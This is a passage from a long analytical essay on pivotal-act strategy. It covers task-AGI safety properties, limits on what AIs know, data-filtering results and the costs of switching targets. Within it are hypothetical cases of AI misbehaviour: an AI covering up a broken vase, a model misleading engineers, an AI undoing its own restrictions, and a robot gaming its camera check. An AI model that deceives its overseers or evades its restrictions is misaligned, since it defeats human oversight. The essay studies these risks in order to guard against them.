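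Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the main milestones by two to four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. During each wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimated delays are much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two. Larger delays seem to require joint limits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) expect one such limit, a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, to gain about a year.

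### Pressure from inside the project

Even an act that removed every rival might not end the time pressure, because the people who control the AI may have their own reasons to hurry. Thomas Cederborg makes this argument in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*.

Cederborg makes the case with a scenario that favors the plan. A group of people with enhanced intelligence keeps improving its enhancement method and, as a precaution, gives each new version to only a quarter of its members. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads them all, protects them permanently from competing projects and keeps everyone sane. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, which would act on its own authority, or to take away the vote of members whom the enhancement has damaged. A popular design for the sovereign already exists, nobody has found a serious flaw in it, and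 the group intends to study it for as long as necessary.

Then the most recently enhanced members realise that the latest version has changed their values. If the others find out, they will probably vote to exclude them. The changed members would lose their say over whose wishes the sovereign follows, how it settles disagreements and who can switch it off. If they get the sovereign launched now, they keep that influence but risk a flaw nobody has noticed. They may prefer that risk, especially if they have come to care about something nobody else values.

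They may also get their way, because they are the most capable thinkers in the group and probably the most persuasive. Some of their arguments would be true. For example, they could warn that the next enhancement might produce a powerful person who hides alien values, without mentioning that an earlier one already has.

The hurry is dangerous because building an AI that does exactly what a design specifies takes a different ability from seeing what is wrong with the design. Cederborg compares this to the difference between putting a man on the moon and predicting how the moon programme will affect society. His example of an overlooked flaw comes from a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake,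 and nobody noticed for years even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

A commenter objected that an act that fails to buy ample time is not pivotal. Another pointed to Arbital's example of uploading researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might fail to solve alignment. Cederborg agreed to change the post's title, but the argument does not depend on the term "pivotal act". If the group rushes, the time bought is still short.

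Cederborg concedes that every added detail makes the story of such a rush less probable, but argues that a single plausible case refutes anyone who claims that the present understanding of these designs is safe to rely on. This standard is too strict. Someone choosing a target act can accept some bad paths if their combined probability is low enough, and one story provides little evidence about that probability.

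For the story to happen, a lot also has to go wrong. The changed members hold a quarter of the votes, so they must win over more than a third of everybody else to reach a majority. Those people know that the enhancement can have hidden side effects, which is why they tried it on only a quarter of the group. They should be suspicious when its newest recipients suddenly want to abandon the agreed plan.

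The post's second case is simpler and more convincing because it requires only ordinary politics, with no secrets or enhancement. Ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign takes a two-thirds majority. One side has enough votes today, but the other grows every year. The larger side can see that it will soon lack the votes to launch the AI it prefers, so it has a reason to launch it while it still can.

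Requiring a larger majority could make matters worse by giving a shrinking majority less time to act. Suppose that support stands at 75% and falls by one percentage point a year. The larger side would have about eight years to win a vote under a two-thirds rule, compared with 25 under a simple majority. A compulsory delay works better. If a launch needed two votes 20 years apart, the shrinking majority would gain nothing by hurrying, since it would lose the second vote. The enhanced group could use the same rule if 20 years was long enough for the others to discover the change in values.

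Cederborg might reply that this blocks only the paths somebody has thought of. But a compulsory delay works against any faction that wants to rush, whatever its motive, as long as the limited AI enforces the rule and the faction cannot change it. The builders would, however, have to agree on the rule, test it and put it into the AI before launch, which would lengthen their work while rivals were catching up.

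Bensinger's preferred act uses uploads, and their speed makes internal pressure harder to manage. If they run 10,000 times faster than normal, a year of political struggle takes about 53 minutes of ordinary time. A faction could form, win the argument and launch its AI before anyone outside knew about the disagreement. The uploads might therefore launch after only a few subjective years of thinking, even if they had thousands before the nearest rival arrived.

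## How does the chosen act shape the AI and the project that builds it?

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky wanted a first AGI to avoid the dangerous topics "that we do not absolutely need". Which topics a project needs depends on its target act, so two projects with different targets would forbid different topics and build different AIs.

The act determines what the AI must be able to do, and therefore which subjects it has to think about. Developers can try to leave out all other subjects. The subjects the AI does need determine which tests matter and which experts the project must hire.

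Suppose one act depends on a new material and another on whole brain emulation. An AI built for the first act needs to know physics, chemistry and some manufacturing, but no psychology. Engineers can test its work by making samples and breaking them. An AI built for the second also needs to know neuroscience, and its developers need people who can tell whether a copied mind is still sane.

### Task AGI and its design

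Both projects would build a task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AI that can complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and gains nothing by trying harder after that. Such an AI could be easier to make safe than a sovereign because it can ask its operators questions as it works and needs only enough power for its tasks. Its developers also have to describe only one job and its possible side effects, instead of everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He still advised listing the problems of a sovereign first and then checking which ones a task AGI makes easier, because people who start with the task AGI may overlook some.

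Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of an AI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should not paint everything else pink in case some of those things count as cars, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. Even describing the goal is hard. A commenter relayed a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to put a block in a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared to be inside on camera. The team fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

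In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote a longer list of design principles as part of an online novel, in which a fictional civilisation called dath ilan plans how to build a limited AI in a hurry. He introduced it in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints it in full. Seven properties from the list and the Arbital pages matter most here:

1. Bounded tasks: the job has an end. If somebody tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, but not how long it must stay full, the broom may flood the workshop.
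2. Limited effort: the AI stops at an adequate solution. It might search for a plan for five minutes, but never until it finds the best possible one.
3. Low impact: the AI avoids side effects that a sensible way of doing the job would not have. A badly designed version could cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, to keep the effects of the cure small.
4. Restricted subjects: the AI learns only what its task requires, and keeps separate subjects apart. While designing a tool for handling molecules, it should not think about its operators.
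5. No detailed models of minds: the AI does not predict what people or other AIs will think. Without such predictions, it would struggle to write a report that misleads a particular engineer.
6. Operator approval: the AI asks before it takes an unfamiliar step, such as inventing a new technology to paint the cars. People also do any crucial part of the thinking that they can manage themselves.
7. Shutdown: operators can stop the AI and everything it has started. An off switch on one broom is little use if that broom has enchanted others.

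Nobody knows how to build all of these into a powerful AI. Limited effort, for example, may not last, because an AI that accepts any adequate plan could accept a plan to turn itself into an AI that never stops optimising.

Some of the properties also conflict. An AI that plans only one day ahead is easier to control, but it can't predict whether its plan will cause harm next year. Yudkowsky proposes a separate component that answers yes-or-no questions about long-term effects. This component can look further ahead because the planner never uses its answers to improve a plan.

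Christiano doubted that operator approval would work on a large scale. In the comments on Arbital, he argued that people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. They would often need advice from other AIs, which would in turn require more human decisions. He proposed an AI that predicts what its operators would say and asks them only occasionally. He expected its wrong predictions to cause ordinary mistakes, since even a crude model of people would show that they do not want to die.

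Yudkowsky feared that a powerful AI would find a proposal that its operators would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. The AI would have predicted their approval correctly, so better predictions would not help. He thought it would be much easier to get a burrito from a cautious AI that had no idea what people thought about the long-term effects of burritos.

### Keeping a subject out

This disagreement matters for the materials project, which does not otherwise need an AI with detailed knowledge of people. Christiano's design would require that knowledge, because the AI would use it to predict its operators.

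Another of Christiano's arguments suggests why leaving out knowledge of people might help. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner or hide the accident. A clumsy cover-up gets the worst reaction from the owner, and a perfect one gets the best, because the owner thinks nothing went wrong. Christiano used the example to argue that honest behaviour and successful deception are clearly separate, with failed deception in between. A perfect cover-up requires the AI to know what the owner will notice and believe, so an AI that knows little about people would have trouble managing one.

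Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only in a few approved ways. Its developers would need a reliable way to notice whenever it began to model a person, including when it was studying something that people had affected. If human monitors had to approve every new subject, an AI that proposed one each second would send them 86,400 requests a day. If each request took a minute and each monitor worked an eight-hour shift, the project would need 180 monitors a day.

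Keeping a fact out of an AI is also hard because facts are connected. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined a brilliant mathematician who never learns whether 333 is a prime number. The mathematician would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111 and ignore the rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to nine. An AI that predicted everything in the world except the contents of someone's basement would have a similar problem. It might build something that served as a model of the basement without officially being one.

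However, a practical exclusion does not have to be perfect. The materials AI can know that it has operators, as long as it can't predict them well enough to manipulate them. A more serious problem, raised in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, is that an AI may conclude that it needs the forbidden subject to do its job, and undo the restriction. The post suggests making the AI able to handle dangerous ideas instead, though its author doesn't know how to do that.

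Christiano thought people would be very unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness. He also thought that if an AI was safe only until it started thinking about people, something was deeply wrong with it. He is right that this would be a bad sign if the restriction were the only protection. But Yudkowsky listed it as one of several protections, and he wanted more than one of them to be able to stop the same disaster.

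### Why emulation needs a different AI

The materials project can at least try to keep its AI from learning about minds, but an emulation project has to decide how much its AI should learn about them. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the state of a brain includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical changes to proteins. The AI has to know which of these details a copy can lose without changing the person.

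Small errors can have large effects if they all go the same way. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* describes the risk that the AI gets serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, slightly wrong and turns the copied person into a psychopath. If each of *N* synapses (the connections between neurons) is wrong by one unit in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about √*N*, but if they are all wrong in the same direction, the errors total *N*. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the total is about ten million times larger when the errors go the same way, even though a test of any single synapse would find an error of the same size in both cases.

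Arbital suggests restricting the AI to modeling neurons, synapses and perhaps two interacting cortical columns, which are small units of the brain's outer layer. This is because the obvious solution, simulating many whole brains to see how they behave, has two problems. If the AI ran millions of them for ten seconds each, it might be creating millions of people and then killing them. It would also have to model minds in exactly the detail that its developers wanted to avoid.

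That restriction makes the AI safer but the test weaker. Two columns could behave correctly even if the complete brain would have an 80% chance of developing schizophrenia. The materials project doesn't have this problem because it can break as many samples as it needs.

A commenter proposed having a second AI try to tell the simulation from the real thing. If the second AI were as clever as the first and couldn't tell them apart, the simulation would presumably be good. But it might always be able to tell them apart, especially if the simulation had to take shortcuts to run fast, and then the test would reject good simulations along with bad ones. The second AI could also miss a serious fault, just as it could miss a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture.

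Emulation makes up for some of this because the uploads, not the AI, would do the thinking about people and politics. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests that a copy of a person might be easier to trust than a language model. The developers would still have to choose the right people to copy, which the materials project does not require.

The table compares the two projects. The entries are judgements based on these arguments, and the materials task is deliberately simple.

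| | Materials task | Whole brain emulation | Can the projects share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One recipe and some samples | One scanner and copies of a few volunteers | Yes |
| Limited effort | Stop when a sample meets the specification | Stop when a copy is good enough, which is hard to define | The method, but not the stopping point |
| Low impact | Few effects outside the laboratory | The same during construction, but the uploads are supposed to change the world | During construction |
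| Subjects allowed | Physics, chemistry, manufacturing | These, plus detailed neuroscience | Only in part |
| Models of minds | None | Neurons and small circuits, but no whole brains | No, the rules conflict |
| Operator approval | Engineers judge the recipe | Engineers judge the scanner, and others judge the person | The procedure, but not the expertise |
| Shutdown | Stop the AI and its machines | Also pause the uploads without harming them | For the AI and its machines |
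| Main test | Break samples | Compare the copy with the original person | No |
| Specialists | Materials scientists | Neuroscientists, psychiatrists and people who can vet volunteers | No |

A project could work on bounded tasks or shutdown before choosing between the materials task and brain emulation. It would have to choose before deciding what its AI may know about brains, because a safeguard designed for the materials task would stop an emulation AI from doing its job.

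### What the project itself needs

The chain of steps that MIRI published in 2017 requires an "operationally adequate" project. Yudkowsky described six conditions for such a project in a document from the same year, which MIRI released in 2022. They are trustworthy command, closure, security, commitment to the common good, an alignment mindset and sufficient resources.

Of the project's requirements, trustworthy command depends least on which act is chosen. It requires everyone with legal or practical control of the AI to understand how dangerous it is. Yudkowsky wanted a board that would not object to the technical leaders having a plan to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public.

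Closure means keeping research inside the project, and security means stopping others from stealing it. Yudkowsky wanted servers with no outside network connection, and security-cleared guards in the server room. He based these standards on a scenario in which the project needs at least a year to align its AI for the chosen act. During that time, anybody with the code could remove the safety features and destroy the world. Even leaked ideas could let a rival build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. If aligning the AI for an act takes three years, the project therefore needs three years of secrecy, and a project that can't keep a secret that long should choose an act that takes less time to align the AI for.

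The resources a project needs also depend on how long its act takes. Yudkowsky asked for a lead of at least a year and called two years adequate. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so none of them would meet his standard today.

How committed a project must be to the common good depends on who will hold power after the act. Yudkowsky expected the first task AGI to be too weak to defend the world against a true superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to keep a veto over every powerful use of AGI, including uploading people and enhancing their intelligence. If they decided that uploads were not real people, nearly all future minds might have no rights, which he thought could be much worse than extinction. Arbital calls the temptation to misuse the AI a moral hazard. The builders of a sovereign face it mainly during development, while the users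 of a task AGI face it for as long as they use the AI. An act that removed the need for a permanent veto would make the outcome depend less on the operators' character.

The alignment mindset is most closely connected to the act. Yudkowsky required the project to follow the minimality principle, write down every assumption behind its safety case, and keep checking whether each was true. One assumption for the materials task would be that the AI cannot predict its operators, while one for emulation would be that tests on small circuits reveal every fault that matters in a whole brain. A team good at checking the first assumption might be very bad at checking the second.

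Yudkowsky did not think a project could get this mindset from written instructions, because some of its ideas would prove wrong and somebody would have to notice before disaster struck. He recommended looking for brilliant computer security researchers as well as machine learning researchers. Merging with a stronger project would not solve the problem either, because a carefully screened team that joins an unscreened one ends up working with unscreened people.

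He also said that a project would probably have to trust him or Soares, or possibly Christiano, to get the mindset right. This is a weakness in the standard, because if people without the mindset can't recognise it, a company's board has no good way to tell an excellent safety lead from a confident bad one.

### Models that already know nearly everything

AI companies now train a general-purpose model on an enormous range of text before deciding what to use it for. By the time anyone could choose a target act, the model has already been trained on material about psychology, computer security and AI research.

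Removing that knowledge afterwards is difficult. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that users can get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests. Developers can also try "unlearning", extra training to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, but a few steps of retraining usually restore it.

Filtering the data before training works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) after removing text related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In one version the team deleted all flagged documents, and in another they also used a small language model to keep the harmless ones in the data for the later part of training. The filtering took less than 1%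 of the computing power needed for training, and the team found no damage to unrelated abilities.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could withstand. That is still little text compared with the models' original training, which used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many.

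Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is a good test of whether developers can separate neighbouring subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. On medical text, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

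In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. They left medical text out of ordinary training and also added steps that made their model worse at predicting it. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) comes closest to letting developers fit an AI's knowledge to the target. Its method, GRAM, puts sensitive subjects in separate modules during a single training run, so developers can include or leave out each one later. GRAM removed subjects as effectively as filtering the training data did, and much more effectively when only some of the data had labels. If it worked for the subjects that matter here, one training run could produce both a materials AI without knowledge of neuroscience and an emulation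 AI with it.

These results are better than a sceptic about exclusion would have predicted, but medicine and biological threats were easy subjects to remove because they fill a limited share of the training data. Knowledge of people is harder to remove because people wrote most of the text, and a model has to learn something about writers to predict what they will write next. A filter that removed everything informative about human minds would leave very little to train on.

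Small leaks can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through the English documents its developers had trained it on.

The experiments measured how hard it was for an outsider to retrain a model, whereas the developers of a task AGI would have to worry about an AI working out the missing subject for itself. A model that can search the web may be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, and that none of their defences withstood an attack that combined such prompts with retraining.

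Some developers of specialised models already choose which subjects a model will learn about before they train it. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, had no training data from viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that training Evo 2 on those viruses' genomes afterwards can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. A materials AI built the same way would need a safeguard against anyone later training it on data about people.

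Ignorance could also make an AI harder to control, if it has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it. Earlier studies found that models that had seen less toxic language were harder to train to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine, where their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for knowledge of people, where the conflict is probably sharper. Christiano wanted the AI to use that knowledge to work out what its operators would object to, while Yudkowsky wanted to leave it out so the AI could not manipulate them. A project that starts from a general-purpose model has already given up Yudkowsky's option, whichever act it later chooses.

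## What does it cost to change the target partway through?

Hardly anyone has written about how a project should switch from one pivotal act to another. An answer has to draw on how a target shapes an AI and on what people have learned from changing course in other large projects.

The closest thing to a direct discussion of this cost is a LessWrong thread about MIRI's change of target. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, criticised MIRI's early plan to build a sovereign AI. A commenter recalled that MIRI deliberately dropped this plan around 2016 and began designing a task AGI instead. Another commenter had an AI system search the record, and the system dated the change to 2014 or 2015.

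Yudkowsky's first plan was to build AGI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a very intelligent AI would have good values. His second plan was the sovereign, and his third was the task AGI. Dai credits him with being able to change his mind on such a subject, which few people can do, but argues that it sometimes took him years and that his new position was often seriously wrong too.

Some of the work remained useful after the change. One participant had always treated the sovereign mainly as a thought experiment for finding flaws. A design that would fail badly in a sovereign would probably be bad for a task AGI too, because both rely on many of the same things. Dai noted that even a task AGI depends on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, though the plan relied somewhat less on having the right theory of ethics.

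The old target may also have held back other plans. Dai had suggested as early as 2004 that MIRI explore enhancing human intelligence, and suspected, without direct evidence, that Yudkowsky's optimism about building AI directly had drawn people away from that idea. Another participant remembered telling people that enhancement needed money and talent, and being asked whether MIRI wasn't already working on it, which it was not. People plan around what they think a well-known project is doing, so if they don't hear that its target has changed, important work can go undone.

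A separate LessWrong exchange raised a harder problem. One participant wanted humanity to halt AI and work on human enhancement, and to consider less consensual options only if that failed. Another asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time they were sure, it would probably be too late to start something else. Any project with a second-choice act has to decide whether to switch while its first choice might still work.

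### What a project loses

Suppose a project spends six months preparing an AI to design a new material, then switches its target to whole brain emulation. The project can keep the work that both targets share, such as the shutdown mechanism, but its AI lacks knowledge of neuroscience and has a safeguard against modelling minds.

The developers may find it hard to teach the model what it lacks, because filtering the training data hinders a model's owners as well as thieves. The owners have far more data and computing power than most thieves, but they might still need to repeat pretraining. GRAM's separate modules would make the change much easier if the developers had trained a neuroscience module at the start.

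Much of the evidence that the AI is safe would also stop applying. A team can't learn whether a copied mind is sane from six months of breaking samples. The old evidence could even mislead the team, because people who have watched an AI behave well for months will tend to trust it, even though its task gave it little reason to think about people.

The project would also have to replace some of its specialists and vet the new ones before letting them do secret work. A government or funder that had agreed to help with a new material might refuse to help create uploads.

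All of this uses up lead time, so the team will be under pressure to check the new plan less carefully than the old one. The new plan will also look better than it is, because six months of work have exposed many of the old plan's faults and nobody has looked nearly as hard for faults in the new one. A team that compares the plans only by their known faults will switch too often.

### What it gains

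The best reason to switch is that the project has found a safer act. Suppose its tests show that the materials AI can predict its operators. The safety case for the current act relied on the AI being unable to do this, so an act that doesn't rely on it may now be a better choice, even if it looked worse at first.

A project also learns things it could only guess at when it chose its target, such as how quickly rivals are moving and which tasks its AI does well. Sticking to the original choice whatever happens would waste that knowledge.

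Switching also lets a team avoid the common mistake of continuing with a failing plan because it has already spent so much on it. The time and money already spent are sunk costs, which are gone whichever act the team chooses. Past work matters only for its effect on the future, such as bringing one act closer to completion.

### When switching pays

Acts A and B, from the discussion of deadlines, show how these costs and gains combine. A takes 10 months and has a 0.3 chance of working, while B takes 16 months and has a 0.6 chance. The value of each act is its chance of working multiplied by the chance that no rival arrives first. The project expected rivals to take six months on average (*L* = 6), so it chose A. Six months later no rival has arrived, A needs four more months, and the project learns that *L* is really 12.

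If the project had known this at the start, it would have chosen B. Now it should switch only if

extra delay < L × ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 12 × 0.693 ≈ 8.3 months

The extra delay from switching is the time left on B minus the four months left on A. Finishing A is worth 0.3 × e^(−4/12) ≈ 0.215. The value of switching depends on how much of the past six months' work also helps with B.

| Months of past work that carry over | Months B still needs | Value of switching if *L* is 12 | Switching pays if *L* is above |
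|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.158 | 17.3 months |
| 3 | 13 | 0.203 | 13.0 months |
| 5 | 11 | 0.240 | 10.1 months |
| 6 | 10 | 0.261 | 8.7 months |

If three months of work carry over, the project should finish A, and if five carry over, it should switch. Even from the start, B would have taken six months longer than A, so switching is worthwhile only if it wastes no more than about 2.3 months of past work.

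A team that sticks with A because it will be ready in four months is not falling for sunk costs, though an outsider might think so. The six months the team has already spent on A are not its reason for continuing.

In practice, a project doesn't know *L*. Suppose five months of work carry over and the project thinks *L* is either 6 or 12. It should switch only if it is at least 70% sure that *L* is 12, because if *L* is 6, switching reduces the value from 0.154 to 0.096. Six months without a rival are some evidence that *L* is 12, but on their own they would raise the probability only from 50% to about 62%.

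The decision is just as sensitive to optimism about B. With five months of work carried over, switching is no longer worthwhile if B's true chance of success is below 0.54. An estimate of 0.6 is only a little over a tenth above that threshold, and a project could easily make an error of that size about a plan it had barely examined.

The case for switching is stronger if a failed act is a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10% if nobody completes an act. Continuing with A then raises that chance by (0.3 − 0.1) × e^(−4/12) ≈ 0.143. Switching to B with only three months of work carried over raises it by (0.6 − 0.1) × e^(−13/12) ≈ 0.169, so the project should switch, even though it should stay with A under the simpler calculation.

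Learning that the deadline is closer than expected is a weaker reason to change targets than it seems. Suppose a project starts on B expecting *L* to be 12, then learns after six months that it is 6. Under the simpler calculation, switching to A is worthwhile only if it saves more than 4.2 months. If half the past work carries over, A needs seven more months and B needs ten, so switching saves only three. The project should finish B, even though it would have chosen A if it had known the deadline from the start.

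### Keeping a change cheap

A project can preserve more of its work in a switch by starting with the parts that both acts need, such as shutdown and security, and leaving target-specific work until later. Five of its first six months might then carry over instead of three. In the example, this raises the value of the best option from 0.215 to 0.240 if the deadline turns out to be longer than expected. If the deadline stays the same, the project loses nothing, as long as the team can do the tasks in either order.

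Some target-specific work should still come early. If a small test could show that an act is impossible, the project should run it at once. If a team spent a year on shutdown before discovering that its brain scanner could never work, it would still have the shutdown mechanism, but it would have lost a year it could have spent preparing another act.

The team should also decide in advance what would make it switch. For example, it might agree to switch to B at month six if *L* then looks longer than about ten months and at least five months of work carry over. People who set such a condition at the start have no past work to defend. The condition also keeps them from switching too often, since a team that starts again every six months will never finish. Nobody can foresee every reason to switch, so the team should also set dates for reconsidering the target whatever has happened.

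A few people could also work on B from the beginning. If three months of the main team's work carried over and the backup team saved one more month, switching would be slightly better than finishing A (0.221 against 0.215). But if taking those people off A delayed it by a month, A would lose about 15% of its value under the original six-month estimate.

Researchers have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reviews their work, which began with economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued in 1959 that pursuing several approaches at once makes most sense when nobody knows enough to choose confidently and there is too little time to try them one after another. Both conditions hold for pivotal acts. The RAND economists also found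 that adding approaches beyond the third or fourth helps little.

According to later research that Lenfle describes, parallel work must also cost little compared with delay and learning. Early studies of a pivotal act meet this condition, but building a second dangerous AI doesn't, because it would create a second chance of catastrophe. A backup team should probably limit itself to designs and tests that don't require building one.

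### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003, to building a community concerned with existential risk around 2006, to the mathematical foundations of alignment in 2013, and to a more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017.

The 2017 programme looked for a way to build AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train modern AI. In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had largely failed. Soares explained that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly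 because it was moving too slowly. He argued that alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so they would do better to drop a plan that is too slow and look for one with a real chance.

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the old research, which took time they could have spent looking for something better. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory. He did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was so difficult, or because the theory was wrong.

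A project that can't tell these causes apart may abandon a good approach. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how American and Soviet teams gave up during the Second World War on using centrifuges to enrich uranium. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with relatively minor innovations, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams had committed too quickly to one basic design and tried only small changes to it. Before dropping a pivotal act because of a failed test, a project should ask whether the test ruled out the act or only one version of it.

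MIRI took more than two years to settle on a new strategy. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its earlier research on a smaller scale, talking with other researchers and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. By then it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had found that policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. It thought the new efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of.

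Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. She accepted that communication and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. A reader of the announcement wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to policy work, which might need quite different skills.

The new teams took time to build. At the end of 2024, MIRI reported that it had spent the past year hiring and training staff. When a reader complained that the report had hardly any details of MIRI's work that year, a member of its communications team replied that much of MIRI's energy had gone into "revving up". MIRI also didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communication and policy. It could wait to find out because its $16 million in reserves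 would last just over two years.

The change therefore took about four years from the announcement that the old research had failed, and MIRI spent at least $5.4 million in each of them. No AI company has a lead that long. A project that already had a backup act might move faster, since MIRI had to find a new plan before it could start hiring for one. Some of MIRI's earlier work remained useful. MIRI believes that its writing from 2021 and 2022 helped people understand its view of the situation, and explaining that view later became one of its main jobs.

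A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that MIRI is still working towards a pivotal act, because an international ban on dangerous AI would be one. On that reading, MIRI changed its target act without giving up the idea of a pivotal act.

### The plutonium gun

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, changed one of its designs much faster. Its laboratory at Los Alamos planned to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium. The alternative, implosion, uses explosives to compress the material, and it had a low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical. According to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer became enthusiastic about implosion after hearing a lecturer mention it in April 1943, and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed to a small programme.

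In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would ruin a gun-type bomb. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month, creating new divisions to design the implosion bomb and its explosives. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's own history, most of the technical staff worked on implosion, and success still did not seem assured.

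On 7 August, three weeks after the decision, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, presented a new timetable. He promised implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The Department of Energy notes that none were ready by the middle of that year. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion device in the Trinity test in July 1945, a year after it gave up the plutonium gun.

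The backup programme was one reason for this speed. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes the researchers Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch on the programme's importance, and argues that a project should stay free to add, change and cancel approaches as its staff learn more. But the programme gave only a modest head start. Gillier and Lenfle found in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the people working on implosion lacked theoretical knowledge, suitable instruments and an established organisation.

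A lot of expensive work also carried over. The laboratory lost its work on the gun when it changed the design, but an implosion bomb could still use the plutonium made by the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. If the laboratory had given up on plutonium altogether, the money spent on Hanford would have done nothing for the war, so Groves was right to care about keeping the reactors useful.

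The project also had a safer fallback in the uranium gun, which Groves expected to deliver by 1 August 1945. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The project finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other.

Lenfle also concludes from the case that managers can combine approaches or add new ones instead of choosing one and discarding the rest. Late in the war, the project found that its methods of enriching uranium worked best at different stages, so it used them one after another. A team with two unfinished pivotal acts might be able to combine them in a similar way. For example, an act that only delayed rivals for a few years could give uploaded researchers the time they needed.

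Los Alamos had a much easier decision than a project choosing between A and B. Measurements showed that the plutonium gun could not work, and once A has no chance of success, switching to an act that might succeed is worth any delay. Alignment researchers rarely get such a clear answer. MIRI's leaders, for example, gave up their main line of research without knowing why it had failed.

Both bomb designs also did the same job, so nobody outside the laboratory had to approve a different goal. Two pivotal acts can leave the world in very different states, so people who accepted one might oppose the other. The laboratory could also test its new design in full, at Trinity, before anyone relied on it. Most pivotal acts can't be tested this way, and a failed one could kill everyone, whereas a failed Trinity test would have wasted time and plutonium.

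The Manhattan Project also had enough resources to pursue several approaches at once, employing about a thousandth of the American population at its peak. Ord adds that AI is not itself a weapon and that the world is not on the brink of total war, and he advises using the history for hints rather than as a detailed guide.

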